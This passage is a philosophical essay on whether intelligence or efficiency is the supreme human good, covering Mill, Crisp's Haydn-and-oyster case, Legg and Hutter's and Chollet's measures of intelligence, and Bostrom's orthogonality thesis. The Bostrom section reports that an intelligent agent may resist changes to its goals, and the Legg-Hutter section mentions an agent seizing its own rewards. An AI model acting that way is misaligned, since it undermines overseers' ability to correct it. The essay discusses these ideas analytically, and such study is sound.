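Even if we trust the judges, their verdict covers more than intelligence, because Mill's higher pleasures also include those of the feelings, the imagination and the moral sentiments. Somebody moved by a friend's kindness is enjoying a higher pleasure without doing anything clever. Since Mill thinks that only enjoyment makes anything good, he has to agree with Protarchus that a life of knowledge without any enjoyment would be worthless to the person living it.

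Mill's test does not produce a fixed class of higher pleasures either, because a pleasure is only higher or lower than another pleasure. Crisp would prefer the taste of the cappuccino at a particular café to any amount of the pleasure of scratching an itch, so by the test the coffee is the higher pleasure. But he would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of the coffee, so the coffee is a lower pleasure than reading philosophy.

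### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp brings back Plato's oyster in a thought experiment. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on earth, and an angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be successful, cheerful and popular, and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

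On Bentham's view, you should choose the oyster's life if the angel makes it long enough. The oyster enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first. If a year of Haydn's life contains a thousand times as much pleasure as a year of the oyster's, the oyster will have had as much pleasure as Haydn after 77,000 years, and more after that. Many people think that Haydn's life is better however long the oyster lives. If they are right, some goods are better than any amount of certain others.

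But the example doesn't show that *intelligence* is one of these goods. Haydn had friends, travelled and enjoyed field sports, and the oyster does none of this. To test whether it is, the angel would have to offer a choice between Haydn's life and that of someone equally sociable and cheerful who had no musical gift. It is far from obvious that Haydn's life would still be better if the other lasted a thousand years.

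Other philosophers who believe in such goods also tend to put a mixture at the top. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) quote James Griffin's suggestion that fifty years at a very high level of well-being outrank any number of years barely worth living. Griffin's high level includes some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, but also satisfying personal relations, appreciation of beauty and the chance to accomplish something.

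Crisp agrees with Mill that one pleasure can outrank any amount of another. He would choose reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of a gentle massage. But he thinks it is "too extreme" to give higher pleasures lexical priority, so that we pursue lower ones only when we can't get any more of the higher. At six o'clock you may have to choose between another chapter of Hegel and a gin and tonic. If higher pleasures always came first, you would get a drink only when you were too tired to read. Crisp thinks it would be quite rational to give up *Northanger Abbey*, but keep Austen's other novels, in return for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure.

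In *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, Saunders denies that Mill gave higher pleasures lexical priority over lower ones. On his reading, people can trade the quality of pleasure against quantity, as they do with wine, and Mill can still answer the case of Haydn and the oyster.

### From mathematics to gossip in 240 steps

Crisp's two judgements about Austen are consistent because one good can outrank another in two ways. It is *strongly superior* if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other, and *weakly superior* if enough of it is better than any amount of the other. All of Austen may outrank any amount of massage even if one novel does not.

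Suppose somebody claims that intellectual work is weakly superior to friendship, meaning that enough evenings of hard mathematics are better than any number of evenings gossiping with a friend. If each evening lasts four hours, we can get from one kind to the other in 240 steps, replacing a minute of mathematics with a minute of gossip each time. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that weak superiority must then hold between the evenings on either side of at least one step. Enough evenings with 97 minutes of mathematics, say, would have to be better than any number of evenings with 96.

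The proof assumes that any two collections of evenings can be compared and that the comparisons are consistent (if one is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third). Suppose a hundred evenings of pure mathematics are better than any number of evenings of pure gossip, and take any mixed kind of evening from the middle of the chain. If the hundred are also better than any number of mixed evenings, then mathematics is weakly superior to the mixture. If they aren't, some number of mixed evenings, perhaps a thousand, is at least as good as the hundred. Those thousand are then better than any number of evenings of gossip, so the mixture is weakly superior to gossip. Either way, weak superiority holds across a shorter part of the chain, and we can repeat the argument until we reach two neighbours, one weakly superior to the other.

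Several philosophers had made the stronger claim that a chain from a strongly superior good to an inferior one must contain a step at which a single item is better than any number of the next. They assumed that a strongly superior good must be infinitely better, and that a finite number of finite steps cannot cross an infinite gap. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz showed that the claim is wrong with an example they call maximally artificial. Three objects are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further copy of an object adds half as much as the copy before it. Copies of the third object are then worth 2 + 1 + ½ and so on, which never exceeds 4, and copies of the second never exceed 6. The first object, at 5, is therefore better than any number of the third, but enough copies of the second are better than the first, and enough copies of the third are better than the second.

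Each step still has a weaker break. Two copies of the first object are worth 7.5, more than any number of the second, and two copies of the second are worth 4.5, more than any number of the third.

The stronger claim is true if we accept Independence, the principle that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) shows that this principle also removes the difference between weak and strong superiority. Suppose that ten evenings of gossip are at least as good as one of mathematics. Then, by Independence, we can replace a hundred evenings of mathematics, one at a time, with a thousand of gossip without making the whole worse. So the hundred evenings of mathematics are not better than every number of evenings of gossip. Anyone who claims that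 they are must also claim that even one evening of mathematics is better than any number of evenings of gossip.

Independence is doubtful here because variety may matter. Even if an evening of mathematics is better than an evening of gossip, someone who has done mathematics from Monday to Thursday may have a better week if she sees a friend on Friday than if she does more mathematics. But anyone who rejects Independence for this reason accepts that the value of an evening's thinking depends on what else is in the thinker's life.

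In 2005, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree on what to conclude from their result. One option is to deny that small steps can ever lead from one good to another that is radically worse, which would mean that many supposedly superior goods are not superior. The other is to accept that a good can be weakly superior to another while being only slightly better. In 2015 they suggested that the first option may suit pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, and the second may suit theories on which things such as achievements are good in themselves.

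Both options are a problem for someone who wants intelligence to be supreme. The first gives up the superiority of intelligence, and the second may leave it only modestly superior, since the first object in the artificial example is worth only two and a half times as much as the third. If she takes the second, she also has to explain why the value of friendship should have a ceiling that intellectual work can exceed. Diminishing returns don't seem to explain this, since the thousandth evening of either gossip or mathematics probably adds less than the first.

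### Two lives

Suppose we score whole lives from 0 to 10 for understanding and for friendship. Life A scores 9 for understanding and 1 for friendship, while life B scores 5 for each. Which life is better depends on how we combine the scores.

| Way of combining the scores | Life A (9, 1) | Life B (5, 5) | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 60% on understanding | 5.8 | 5 | A |
| Weighted sum, 40% on understanding | 4.2 | 5 | B |
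| Product | 9 | 25 | B |
| Sum of squares | 82 | 50 | A |
| Lexical priority for understanding | 9 first, then 1 | 5 first, then 5 | A |

If *w* is the weight on understanding in a weighted sum, A scores 9*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 8*w*, and B always scores 5, so A is better only when understanding has more than half the weight. But even someone who gives understanding 90% of the weight thinks that a large enough gain in friendship can make up for a small loss of understanding. She thinks intelligence matters most, which is a much weaker claim than that it is supreme.

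Multiplying the scores treats the two goods as complements. Starting from A, another point of friendship adds 9 to the product, while another point of understanding adds only 1. In an appendix to *Millian Superiorities*, John Broome and Rabinowicz make a similar point about food and entertainment. When food is scarce, any improvement in nourishment may be better than any change in entertainment, and when food is plentiful the reverse may be true. Similarly, a clever but lonely person may have reason to put friendship first, and a sociable person who has learned little may have reason to put understanding first.

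The product has a drawback too. A hermit with no friends would score 0 however much he understood, which seems too harsh. The result also depends on what counts as zero. If we decided that even a friendless person deserved 10 points, and so added 10 to everyone's friendship score, A would beat B by 99 to 75.

Lexical priority ranks A higher because 9 is more than 5, and friendship could only break a tie. For the same reason, a life at (9.1, 0) would be better than a life at (9, 9). On this view, a person with a fine mind and many close friends should give up all her friends for an improvement in her understanding that she might not notice. Hardie thought this kind of sacrifice too great even for the sake of philosophy.

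The case for specialising is stronger than this suggests. Hard subjects take years of concentration, and someone who divides her time may never get very far in them. If a woman's real choice is between (9, 1) and (2, 2), the first is better even if we multiply the scores, by 9 to 4. A weaker argument is that we should add the squares of the scores, which makes one outstanding achievement worth more than two moderate ones. Many people do admire a great mathematician more than a man who is fairly good at everything, but they are responding to his excellence, which is different from living well.

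However, the case for specialising supports friendship as much as it supports understanding. A life at (1, 9) has the same product and sum of squares as life A. A woman who spends forty years looking after her friends and neighbours, and never reads a book, has specialised as thoroughly as the mathematician.

Philosophers who accept something like lexical priority have also disagreed about which good should have it. W. D. Ross, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report, thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue, because virtue begins higher on the scale of value than pleasure ever reaches. One can rank virtue above knowledge in the same way, and Kant put the good will above intelligence and every other gift. Suppose a woman could raise her understanding of human nature from 9 to 9.1 by secretly reading her friend's letters. She should leave them alone if virtue has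 priority, but if understanding does, she should read them even if she loses her friend as a result.

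## Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

Plato and Aristotle mostly had understanding in mind when they praised the intellect. Researchers in artificial intelligence usually mean something more practical by intelligence. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes intelligent behaviour as "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals". On a definition like this, a system can be highly intelligent without understanding or enjoying anything, as long as it reaches its goals.

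### Legg and Hutter's measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter expressed this idea mathematically. They started with ten definitions of human intelligence, most by psychologists. Some stress learning and others stress adapting to new circumstances. R. J. Sternberg's is about a person's skill in getting whatever he or she wants from life, which might be good grades for one person and a career in basketball for another. Legg and Hutter noticed that nearly all the definitions imply success at something but don't specify what. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

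In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and a player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, but a player who notices that they are biased may do better by changing her guess. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns a reward.

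An agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in an environment. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

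Suppose there were only two environments, one with a *K* of 1 and the other with a *K* of 3.

| | Simple environment (*K* = 1) | Complex environment (*K* = 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/2 | 1/8 | |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 |

B earns more reward in total (1.3 against 1.1), but A gets the higher score because the simple environment counts four times as much as the complex one.

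Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but we would think less of someone who chose it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. The weighting matters because B would win if all environments counted equally. Someone whose life depended on what happened in the complex environment would rather have B's help, whatever the scores.

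Time raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends eighty rounds exploring, earns 0.2 a round on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After a hundred rounds the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after a thousand the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Which did better depends on how much we care about the near future. Legg and Hutter didn't want people to have to choose how much weight to give it, so they required each environment to limit its total reward to 1, which makes any preference for earlier rewards part of the environment.

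The measure gives sensible results in some familiar cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher because it would do fairly well in many environments. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which always chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward, would get the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI or calculate *K* in general, so Legg and Hutter offer the measure as a definition, not a practical test.

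Some critics complained that the definition leaves out consciousness, emotion, love and the soul. Legg and Hutter replied that they aren't denying that such things exist, but that for their purposes these things matter only if they measurably affect performance. This is a reasonable answer from people who want to build powerful machines. But someone comparing human lives cannot give the same answer, because whether love matters only through its effect on performance is part of the dispute.

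### Curing and harming

Suppose the simple environment is a hospital ward (a real ward would need an enormously longer program). Agent A chooses from a shelf of medicines and receives a reward whenever a patient recovers. Now suppose we change only what the symbols stand for, so that the bottles contain poison and A receives the same reward whenever a patient dies. The program that turns A's choices into observations and rewards is the same, so *K* is still 1 and A's expected reward is still 0.9. A's score is also still 0.475, because the formula has no term for what the reward is given for.

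Legg and Hutter's full sum puts good doctors at an even greater disadvantage. It covers every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward is limited, so it includes wards where an agent earns rewards by curing people and wards where it earns them by killing people. A doctor who refuses to kill anyone earns nothing in the second kind of ward. An equally skilled doctor without scruples does well in both and gets the higher score. The measure assumes that every agent wants as much reward as possible, so it treats the first doctor's unwillingness to kill in the same way as incompetence.

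Legg and Hutter also consider an agent that controls its own rewards. A perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever and do nothing else, which they compare to taking drugs. They therefore keep control of the rewards away from the agent, since the framework would otherwise become meaningless. So the agent's goals have to come from outside it, and its score doesn't measure whether those goals are good.

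### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks intelligence is not the same as skill. A program can play a game well just by practicing an enormous amount. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. With unlimited practice, even a large table of situations and responses could master a video game. Legg and Hutter say they wouldn't mind if an agent looked up its answers in such a table, provided it performed well in enough environments. Chollet objects because such a system would fail as soon as it met a situation that was not in the table.

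He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, where efficiency means the skill it gets from a given amount of knowledge and practice. Roughly, a system's score on a task is

value × skill × difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. "Difficulty" here means how far the task requires the learner to go beyond what it met in training. "Experience" is the relevant new information it received, so repeating a lesson to someone who has already grasped it adds nothing.

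For example, suppose two people learn a card game with a difficulty of 0.5, and both reach a skill level of 0.8. Both start with 0.2 of prior knowledge, but one needs 0.2 of experience and the other needs 0.6. If the value of the game is 1, the quick learner scores (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1, and the slow learner scores (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. By Chollet's definition, the quick learner is twice as intelligent at this task, although they now play equally well.

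Chollet also denies that one scale can rank every possible mind. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but she could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is similarly specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet concludes that we have to choose a range of tasks before we can measure intelligence, and he calls the value of one range over another "entirely subjective".

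In Chollet's formula, "value" is the weight a researcher gives to skill at a task. A researcher could give healing a value of 1 and poisoning a value of 0, so that a talent for poisoning would add nothing to a system's score. But the preference for healing would be the researcher's. A system that can learn to heal from a few examples might learn to poison just as quickly, even if the researcher does not count that skill. Chollet says he does not try to explain why a system should pursue the goal of becoming skilled. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)*, a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, similarly observes that his definition does not depend on whether a system can set its own goals.

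### A ticket for any journey

If an ability is equally helpful for curing people and for poisoning them, it provides no basis for choosing between the two. The value of using it depends at least partly on the goal. In this sense intelligence is an instrumental good, though one that is useful for almost any goal.

Whatever a person wants, she has some reason to want intelligence, which is not true of the ability to play the violin. But this breadth does not seem enough to give intelligence a special rank, because money is also useful for almost any purpose and few people conclude that it is the supreme good.

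The argument doesn't show that intelligence is *only* an instrumental good, because a thing can be useful and also worth having for itself. Someone who loves hard problems might choose her goals to have something to think about, as a golfer tries to get the ball into the hole for the sake of the game. Her thinking may be a final good, which is consistent with Legg and Hutter's formula.

It is harder to believe that exercising intelligence outranks every other good in a life. A poisoner who plans his crimes ingeniously may exercise his intelligence as much as a doctor who diagnoses rare diseases. If nothing else matters as much, their lives go about equally well. A defender of intelligence could accept this, since the claim is about welfare and a wicked man may be doing well for himself. But most people who think the doctor's life is better think so partly because of what she uses her intelligence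 for.

It would also be odd to make the ability to reach goals one's only goal, because a person with no other goals would have nothing to use that ability for.

Intelligence helps people get many things they commonly want. The psychologist Gottfredson is the usual source for the claim that cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of a person's education, income and occupational status. We should expect this if intelligence is the ability to reach goals, but it is little evidence of whether the goals were worth reaching. A man may earn the salary he aimed for and regret the evenings he gave up for it. Even if intelligent people turned out to be happier, we would still have to ask whether the cause was thinking itself or being able to afford a better house.

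### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle made a similar distinction in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He calls the ability to find means to any end cleverness, which he says deserves praise if the end is noble but is mere smartness if the end is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires good character, because wickedness distorts people's view of what is worth aiming at. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

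Aristotle also considers a clever bad man who works out how to get what he wants, and gets it. In one sense the man has deliberated correctly, but he "will have got for himself a great evil". This is a claim about the man's own welfare as well as about his victims. Someone who successfully schemes to take over his brother's business, for example, may become rich but lose his relationship with his brother. Aristotle therefore wouldn't accept that the poisoner and the doctor are doing equally well. Anyone who thinks a successful villain may be perfectly happy will find this unconvincing, but even then, the villain's happiness depends on what he wanted and not just on how cleverly he pursued it.

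Aristotle observes that young people can become good at geometry and mathematics but don't seem to become practically wise. Mathematics deals with abstractions, while practical wisdom also requires familiarity with particular things, which takes years of experience. This still seems true. We would be surprised if people asked a brilliant nineteen-year-old mathematician for advice about their marriages.

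It is less clear whether practical wisdom chooses ends. Aristotle says that virtue makes us aim at the right target and practical wisdom makes us take the right means, which suggests that practical wisdom only serves ends set by something else. But he also describes practical wisdom as a true grasp of the end. On either reading, cleverness alone cannot supply a good end.

He did not think good intentions were enough either. Children and animals can be naturally brave or fair-minded, but he says these qualities can do harm without reason to guide them, much as a strong man who cannot see may have a bad fall. A kind but foolish friend can do similar harm by giving away your secret in the hope of helping you. So intelligence belongs in a good life, because people need it to act well.

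Kant's argument is also about what accompanies intelligence. He listed intelligence first among the gifts that can become harmful in a person without a good will. This supports the view that intelligence cannot be what makes other things good, but it does not show that intelligence is merely a means. Happiness is on the same list, and hardly anybody thinks it is merely a means.

### Nearly any goal

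Bostrom (2012) makes a more general claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi forever. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends.

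He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that could alter itself and badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it does not imply that every goal is equally likely or that it would be easy to give a machine the goal we wanted.

One might object that a sufficiently intelligent being would form beliefs about what is good and bad, and that these beliefs would change what it wanted. This objection fails if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Bostrom thinks it fails even if Hume was wrong. The being might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, as a smoker may sincerely believe he ought to stop yet keep smoking. Or it might be extremely good at planning without ever forming those moral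 beliefs.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* looks for the same pattern in humans and gives examples of highly intelligent people whose ethics seem to have owed little to their intelligence. A few examples can't show that the two are unrelated, but they make it hard to believe that great intelligence guarantees good values.

Greater intelligence might even make a bad goal harder to correct. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them tomorrow, so it usually has a reason to prevent them from changing. A more intelligent agent would be more likely to see this and better at preventing the change. There are exceptions. An agent might have a reason to change its other goals in order to become more compassionate, for example, but only if it already wanted to become so.

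*The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* objects that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from values too sharply. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. A mouse learns where the cat sleeps but not how many tiles are on the floor. This seems right about evolved minds. Bostrom himself expects an alien produced by evolution to care about things like food, injury and its offspring, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Swindlers and nurses also have much the same evolved needs. So even if human intelligence always comes with some values, the objection gives us no reason to think that more intelligence comes with better ones.

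### Reason that judges ends

Many philosophers would say that planning is only part of reason, and that a fully reasonable person also judges whether her ends are worth pursuing. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he suffers as anyone else would. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, although the man may have made no mistake in his planning.

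Bostrom is willing to grant that Parfit's man may lack something that full rationality requires. But the man can still be extremely good at prediction and planning, which is all that Bostrom means by intelligence. He makes a similar argument about morality. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a mind might be superb at reaching its goals and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

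A defender of intelligence could reply that Bostrom's definition is too narrow. Some psychologists have used the word more broadly. Alfred Binet, whom Legg and Hutter quote, identified intelligence with judgement, good sense and the ability to adapt to circumstances. If intelligence includes judging ends well, then it is not equally useful for curing and poisoning, and the argument from the hospital ward fails.

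But this changes the defender's claim. Good judgement about ends is practical wisdom, and someone who calls it intelligence can no longer assume that chess champions, mathematicians or people who do well in intelligence tests have more of it than other people do. A farmer who left school at fourteen may have a great deal. The claim that wisdom is the supreme good is more plausible than the claim that problem-solving power is, but an argument for the first does not support the second.

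The best way to defend intelligence as the supreme good is to show that enough problem-solving power would become wisdom. *Architectural Wisdom (2026)* argues against the view that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data. It says that intelligence is the ability to pursue a given goal, while wisdom includes judging whether the goal is worth the effort. It supports this distinction with the orthogonality thesis, which would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. But someone who thinks that intelligence grows into wisdom will reject that thesis, so the argument is unlikely to persuade her.

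She also has a point, because intelligence does help people judge their ends. Suppose a man wants a bigger house. If he predicts well, he will see that he can only afford one an hour from his office, and that he would get home after his children had gone to bed. He may then stop wanting the house, but only because he already cares about seeing his children. He can predict how the move would change his life, but he still has to judge whether the house is worth it. Parfit's man can predict Tuesday's pain as accurately as anyone, but he doesn't care about it.

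Aristotle did not consider even practical wisdom supreme. He compared it to medicine, which is practised for the sake of health and has no authority over it. In the same way, he thought, practical wisdom helps make philosophical wisdom possible. One can reject his ranking of philosophical wisdom above practical wisdom and still accept the comparison. Good judgement about what is worth having is valuable largely because it leads us to things worth having.

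### Intelligence and the survival of the species

If intelligence is valuable mainly for its results, it matters whether those results are good in the long run. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that nobody has shown that intelligence even helps a species survive in the long run. He accepts that general intelligence has made human beings extraordinarily powerful, and that it makes science, art and moral reflection possible. But *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old, and organisms with nothing like general intelligence have lasted far longer. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

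Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. The asteroid impact that killed off most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago eliminated about three quarters of all species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food and to live in burrows or in water. The surviving mammals had modest brains, which grew larger later as mammals spread into places the dinosaurs had left empty. Klotz thinks it significant that palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped, but he says the analyses he cites did not include it as a variable, so perhaps nobody tested for it. He also concedes that no animal alive at the time was intelligent enough to foresee an asteroid or do anything about it.

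His evidence about brain size is more interesting, because it suggests that a large brain may be good for an animal but bad for its species. Sol and colleagues found in 2007 that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in the wild. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found in 2016 that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters and take longer to wean their young.

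Finally, Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that leads a species to endanger itself. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent agriculture and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Genetic engineering might cure diseases or create new ones. He thinks this danger comes from general intelligence itself, not from an accident of human history.

He measures success by how long a species lasts, because survival is a precondition of every other achievement and because this measure, unlike technology or culture, doesn't favour clever species. He admits that there are other measures, including geographical range, total mass and effect on the environment, and that choosing between them involves value judgements. Human beings do very well when measured by their effect on the environment, but badly by total mass.

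Even if we accept the measure, his comparison is unfair. *Homo sapiens* is one species, while horseshoe crabs are a group of related genera and cyanobacteria are a much larger group still. Klotz also mentions sharks, which have lasted for over 400 million years, but we are vertebrates too, and if we count the whole group, our own lineage is at least as old. He is also comparing a species that is still alive with groups he picked because they have lasted so long. Our short history so far is no reason to expect us to die out early. Klotz acknowledges part of this problem, which he calls survivorship bias, and says he is claiming only that the value of intelligence is unproven. The comparison supports that modest claim but gives very little support to his suggestion that intelligence may do more harm than good.

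Survival is also a doubtful measure of how well a species has done. Other goods depend on it, but they also depend on oxygen, and we don't judge how well people are living by how much they breathe. A species needs to last long enough for its members to live good lives, but one that lasts ten times as long hasn't necessarily done ten times as well. Klotz's cyanobacteria are in much the same position as Crisp's oyster, but without the oyster's pleasure, so their three billion years may contain nothing that is good for anyone.

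A neutral measure isn't necessarily relevant. Number of legs, for example, is also neutral between clever and stupid species. Klotz partly grants this when he says that understanding, beauty and moral reasoning may have a value that doesn't depend on how long a species survives. The supreme human good concerns what makes a person's life go well, and a person could live well even in the last century of human history.

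Klotz's argument is more successful against people who praise intelligence for its results. If they call it supremely useful because it protects us, they also have to count the dangers it has created. The strongest objection, in his view, is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid or deliberately prevent a mass extinction. He replies that humans have so far invented new dangers faster than they have learned to control them, and he suspects that any intelligent species would do the same. But his evidence comes from a single species, which has not gone extinct.

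## Efficiency as a measure of value

People who value intelligence for its results usually want those results using as few resources as possible. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A person who asks whether she could have got as much from every meal, friendship and holiday with less time, effort or money treats efficiency as what matters most. Whether she is right depends first on what she counts as results and resources.

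### Two carers at lunchtime

Two carers work in a home for old people. In an hour, the first feeds six residents, while the second feeds three and sits and talks with each of them.

| What we count in the hour | First carer | Second carer |
|---|---|---|
| Residents fed | 6 | 3 |
| Residents given twenty minutes of company | 0 | 3 |

Suppose one carer feeds six residents in an hour, while another feeds three and spends twenty minutes with each. If we count meals, the first carer is twice as efficient. If we count residents who had twenty minutes of company, she scores zero and her colleague scores three. Both calculations are correct. A manager who has to get everyone fed before the doctor comes has good reason to count meals, while a man whose widowed mother hardly speaks to anyone from one week to the next has good reason to count company.

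We could count both meals and company. Suppose a meal is worth one point and twenty minutes of company is worth *c* points. The first carer then scores 6 and the second scores 3 + 3*c*, so the second is more efficient if *c* is greater than 1. But somebody has to choose *c*, and a fixed *c* is too simple, because three residents who have eaten nothing all day need lunch more than the others need a chat.

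*The fallacy of the equity-efficiency trade off* (Reidpath, Olafsdottir and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea of efficiency to physics and engineering. An engine turns only part of its heat into motion, and only part of the motion does useful work. Which part is useful depends on what people want. Heat from a car's engine is wasted in summer but keeps the passengers warm in winter. Similarly, workers in a factory may disagree with the management about what the factory should produce, and therefore about how efficient it is.

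People also have to decide what to count as an input. On the rota, the manager counts the second carer's twenty minutes with each resident as an input. But the carer may enjoy these conversations more than any other part of her job, in which case the time is also a benefit to her.

A higher ratio is not always better, even when everyone agrees about the output. Reidpath and colleagues point out that putting more into a system can raise its output while lowering its efficiency. Suppose the home has nine residents. The first carer can feed six of them in an hour, but the other three have trouble swallowing and take her a second hour. Her average then falls from six residents an hour to four and a half. If only the ratio mattered, she should stop after the first hour, leaving three residents unfed.

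For this reason, people who want efficiency usually fix one side of the ratio. In *PPBS*, the political scientist Wildavsky (1967) described "pure efficiency" as meeting an objective at the lowest cost, or achieving as much of it as possible with given resources. We can sensibly ask whether the carer could feed all nine residents in less than two hours, but only after somebody has made feeding them all the objective.

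### Why efficiency is not one aim among others

Politicians often list efficiency among the aims of policy, alongside fairness and freedom, and talk about trading some of one for more of another. The economist Le Grand (1990), in *Equity versus efficiency*, questioned whether efficiency can compete with equity, or fairness. Two aims can compete only if they are aims in the same sense, as fairness and economic growth are. A policy is efficient if it achieves as much as possible of our aims, so the word means nothing until we specify them. If fairness is one of our aims, a policy that sacrifices fairness and gains nothing else we want is inefficient. Hoberg and Baumgärtner (2014), in *Value pluralism, trade-offs and efficiencies*, report the challenge that anyone who thinks the trade-off is between two final goods has to explain why efficiency is one of them.

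In a book chapter with the same title, Le Grand gives the example of an anti-smoking campaign that might lengthen everyone's life but help better-off people most, because they respond to it more. The clearest way to describe this is that people live longer but the gap in lifespan between rich and poor has grown. We can then argue about how many years of life are worth how much equality. Some people would instead call the result a gain in efficiency and a loss in equity, a common description that Reidpath and colleagues complain amounts to "a trade off between a trade off and equity".

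Describing the conflict differently does not remove it. Higher benefits may still reduce people's incentive to work. How often this happens is a question for economists. *Social Democracy and the Efficiency-Equality trade-off* observes that Western countries have managed both growth and redistribution.

Hoberg and Baumgärtner call a situation value-efficient if nobody could get more of one thing we value without getting less of another. A third carer who feeds three residents in an hour and spends the rest of it looking at her phone would be inefficient by this test, because the second carer provides as many meals and more company. The test is hard to object to, but it settles very little, because it does not rank the first two carers, each of whom provides more of one thing and less of the other.

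Economists often use a similar test called Pareto efficiency. A situation passes if we cannot make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. For example, if one of two hungry children has a whole cake and would mind losing a slice, the situation passes. Staveren reports the complaint that this test allows dramatically unequal results.

Anyone who thinks efficiency is the supreme human good has to say what counts as output. If the output includes everything worth having, in the right proportions, efficiency cannot conflict with friendship or fairness, because any loss of these is a loss of output. Efficiency then has no other good to outrank, and the disagreement is about the proportions. If the output leaves something out, as a count of meals leaves out company, efficiency can conflict with what is missing, and anyone who holds this view still has to explain why the things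 counted should take priority. Writing about economic policy, Lefeber and Vietorisz (2016) say that we should carry out agreed policies as efficiently as possible, but that efficiency for its own sake cannot be a goal.

### How a means becomes an end

Few people would say that efficiency is an end in itself, but many live as if it were. Mill noticed something similar about money. People want it at first for what it can buy, and some end up wanting to have it more than to spend it.

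The German sociologist Max Weber gave a similar account of whole societies in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save and that nothing they did could change this. Their pastors advised anxious believers to work hard and methodically, because this would give them confidence that they were among the chosen. Calvinists also thought it sinful to waste time or spend money on luxuries, so those who did well put their profits back into their businesses. Later generations stopped worrying about salvation but went on working in the same way, partly because they had to compete with others who did. Weber thought that people now had to work like this even if, unlike the Puritans, they didn't want to.

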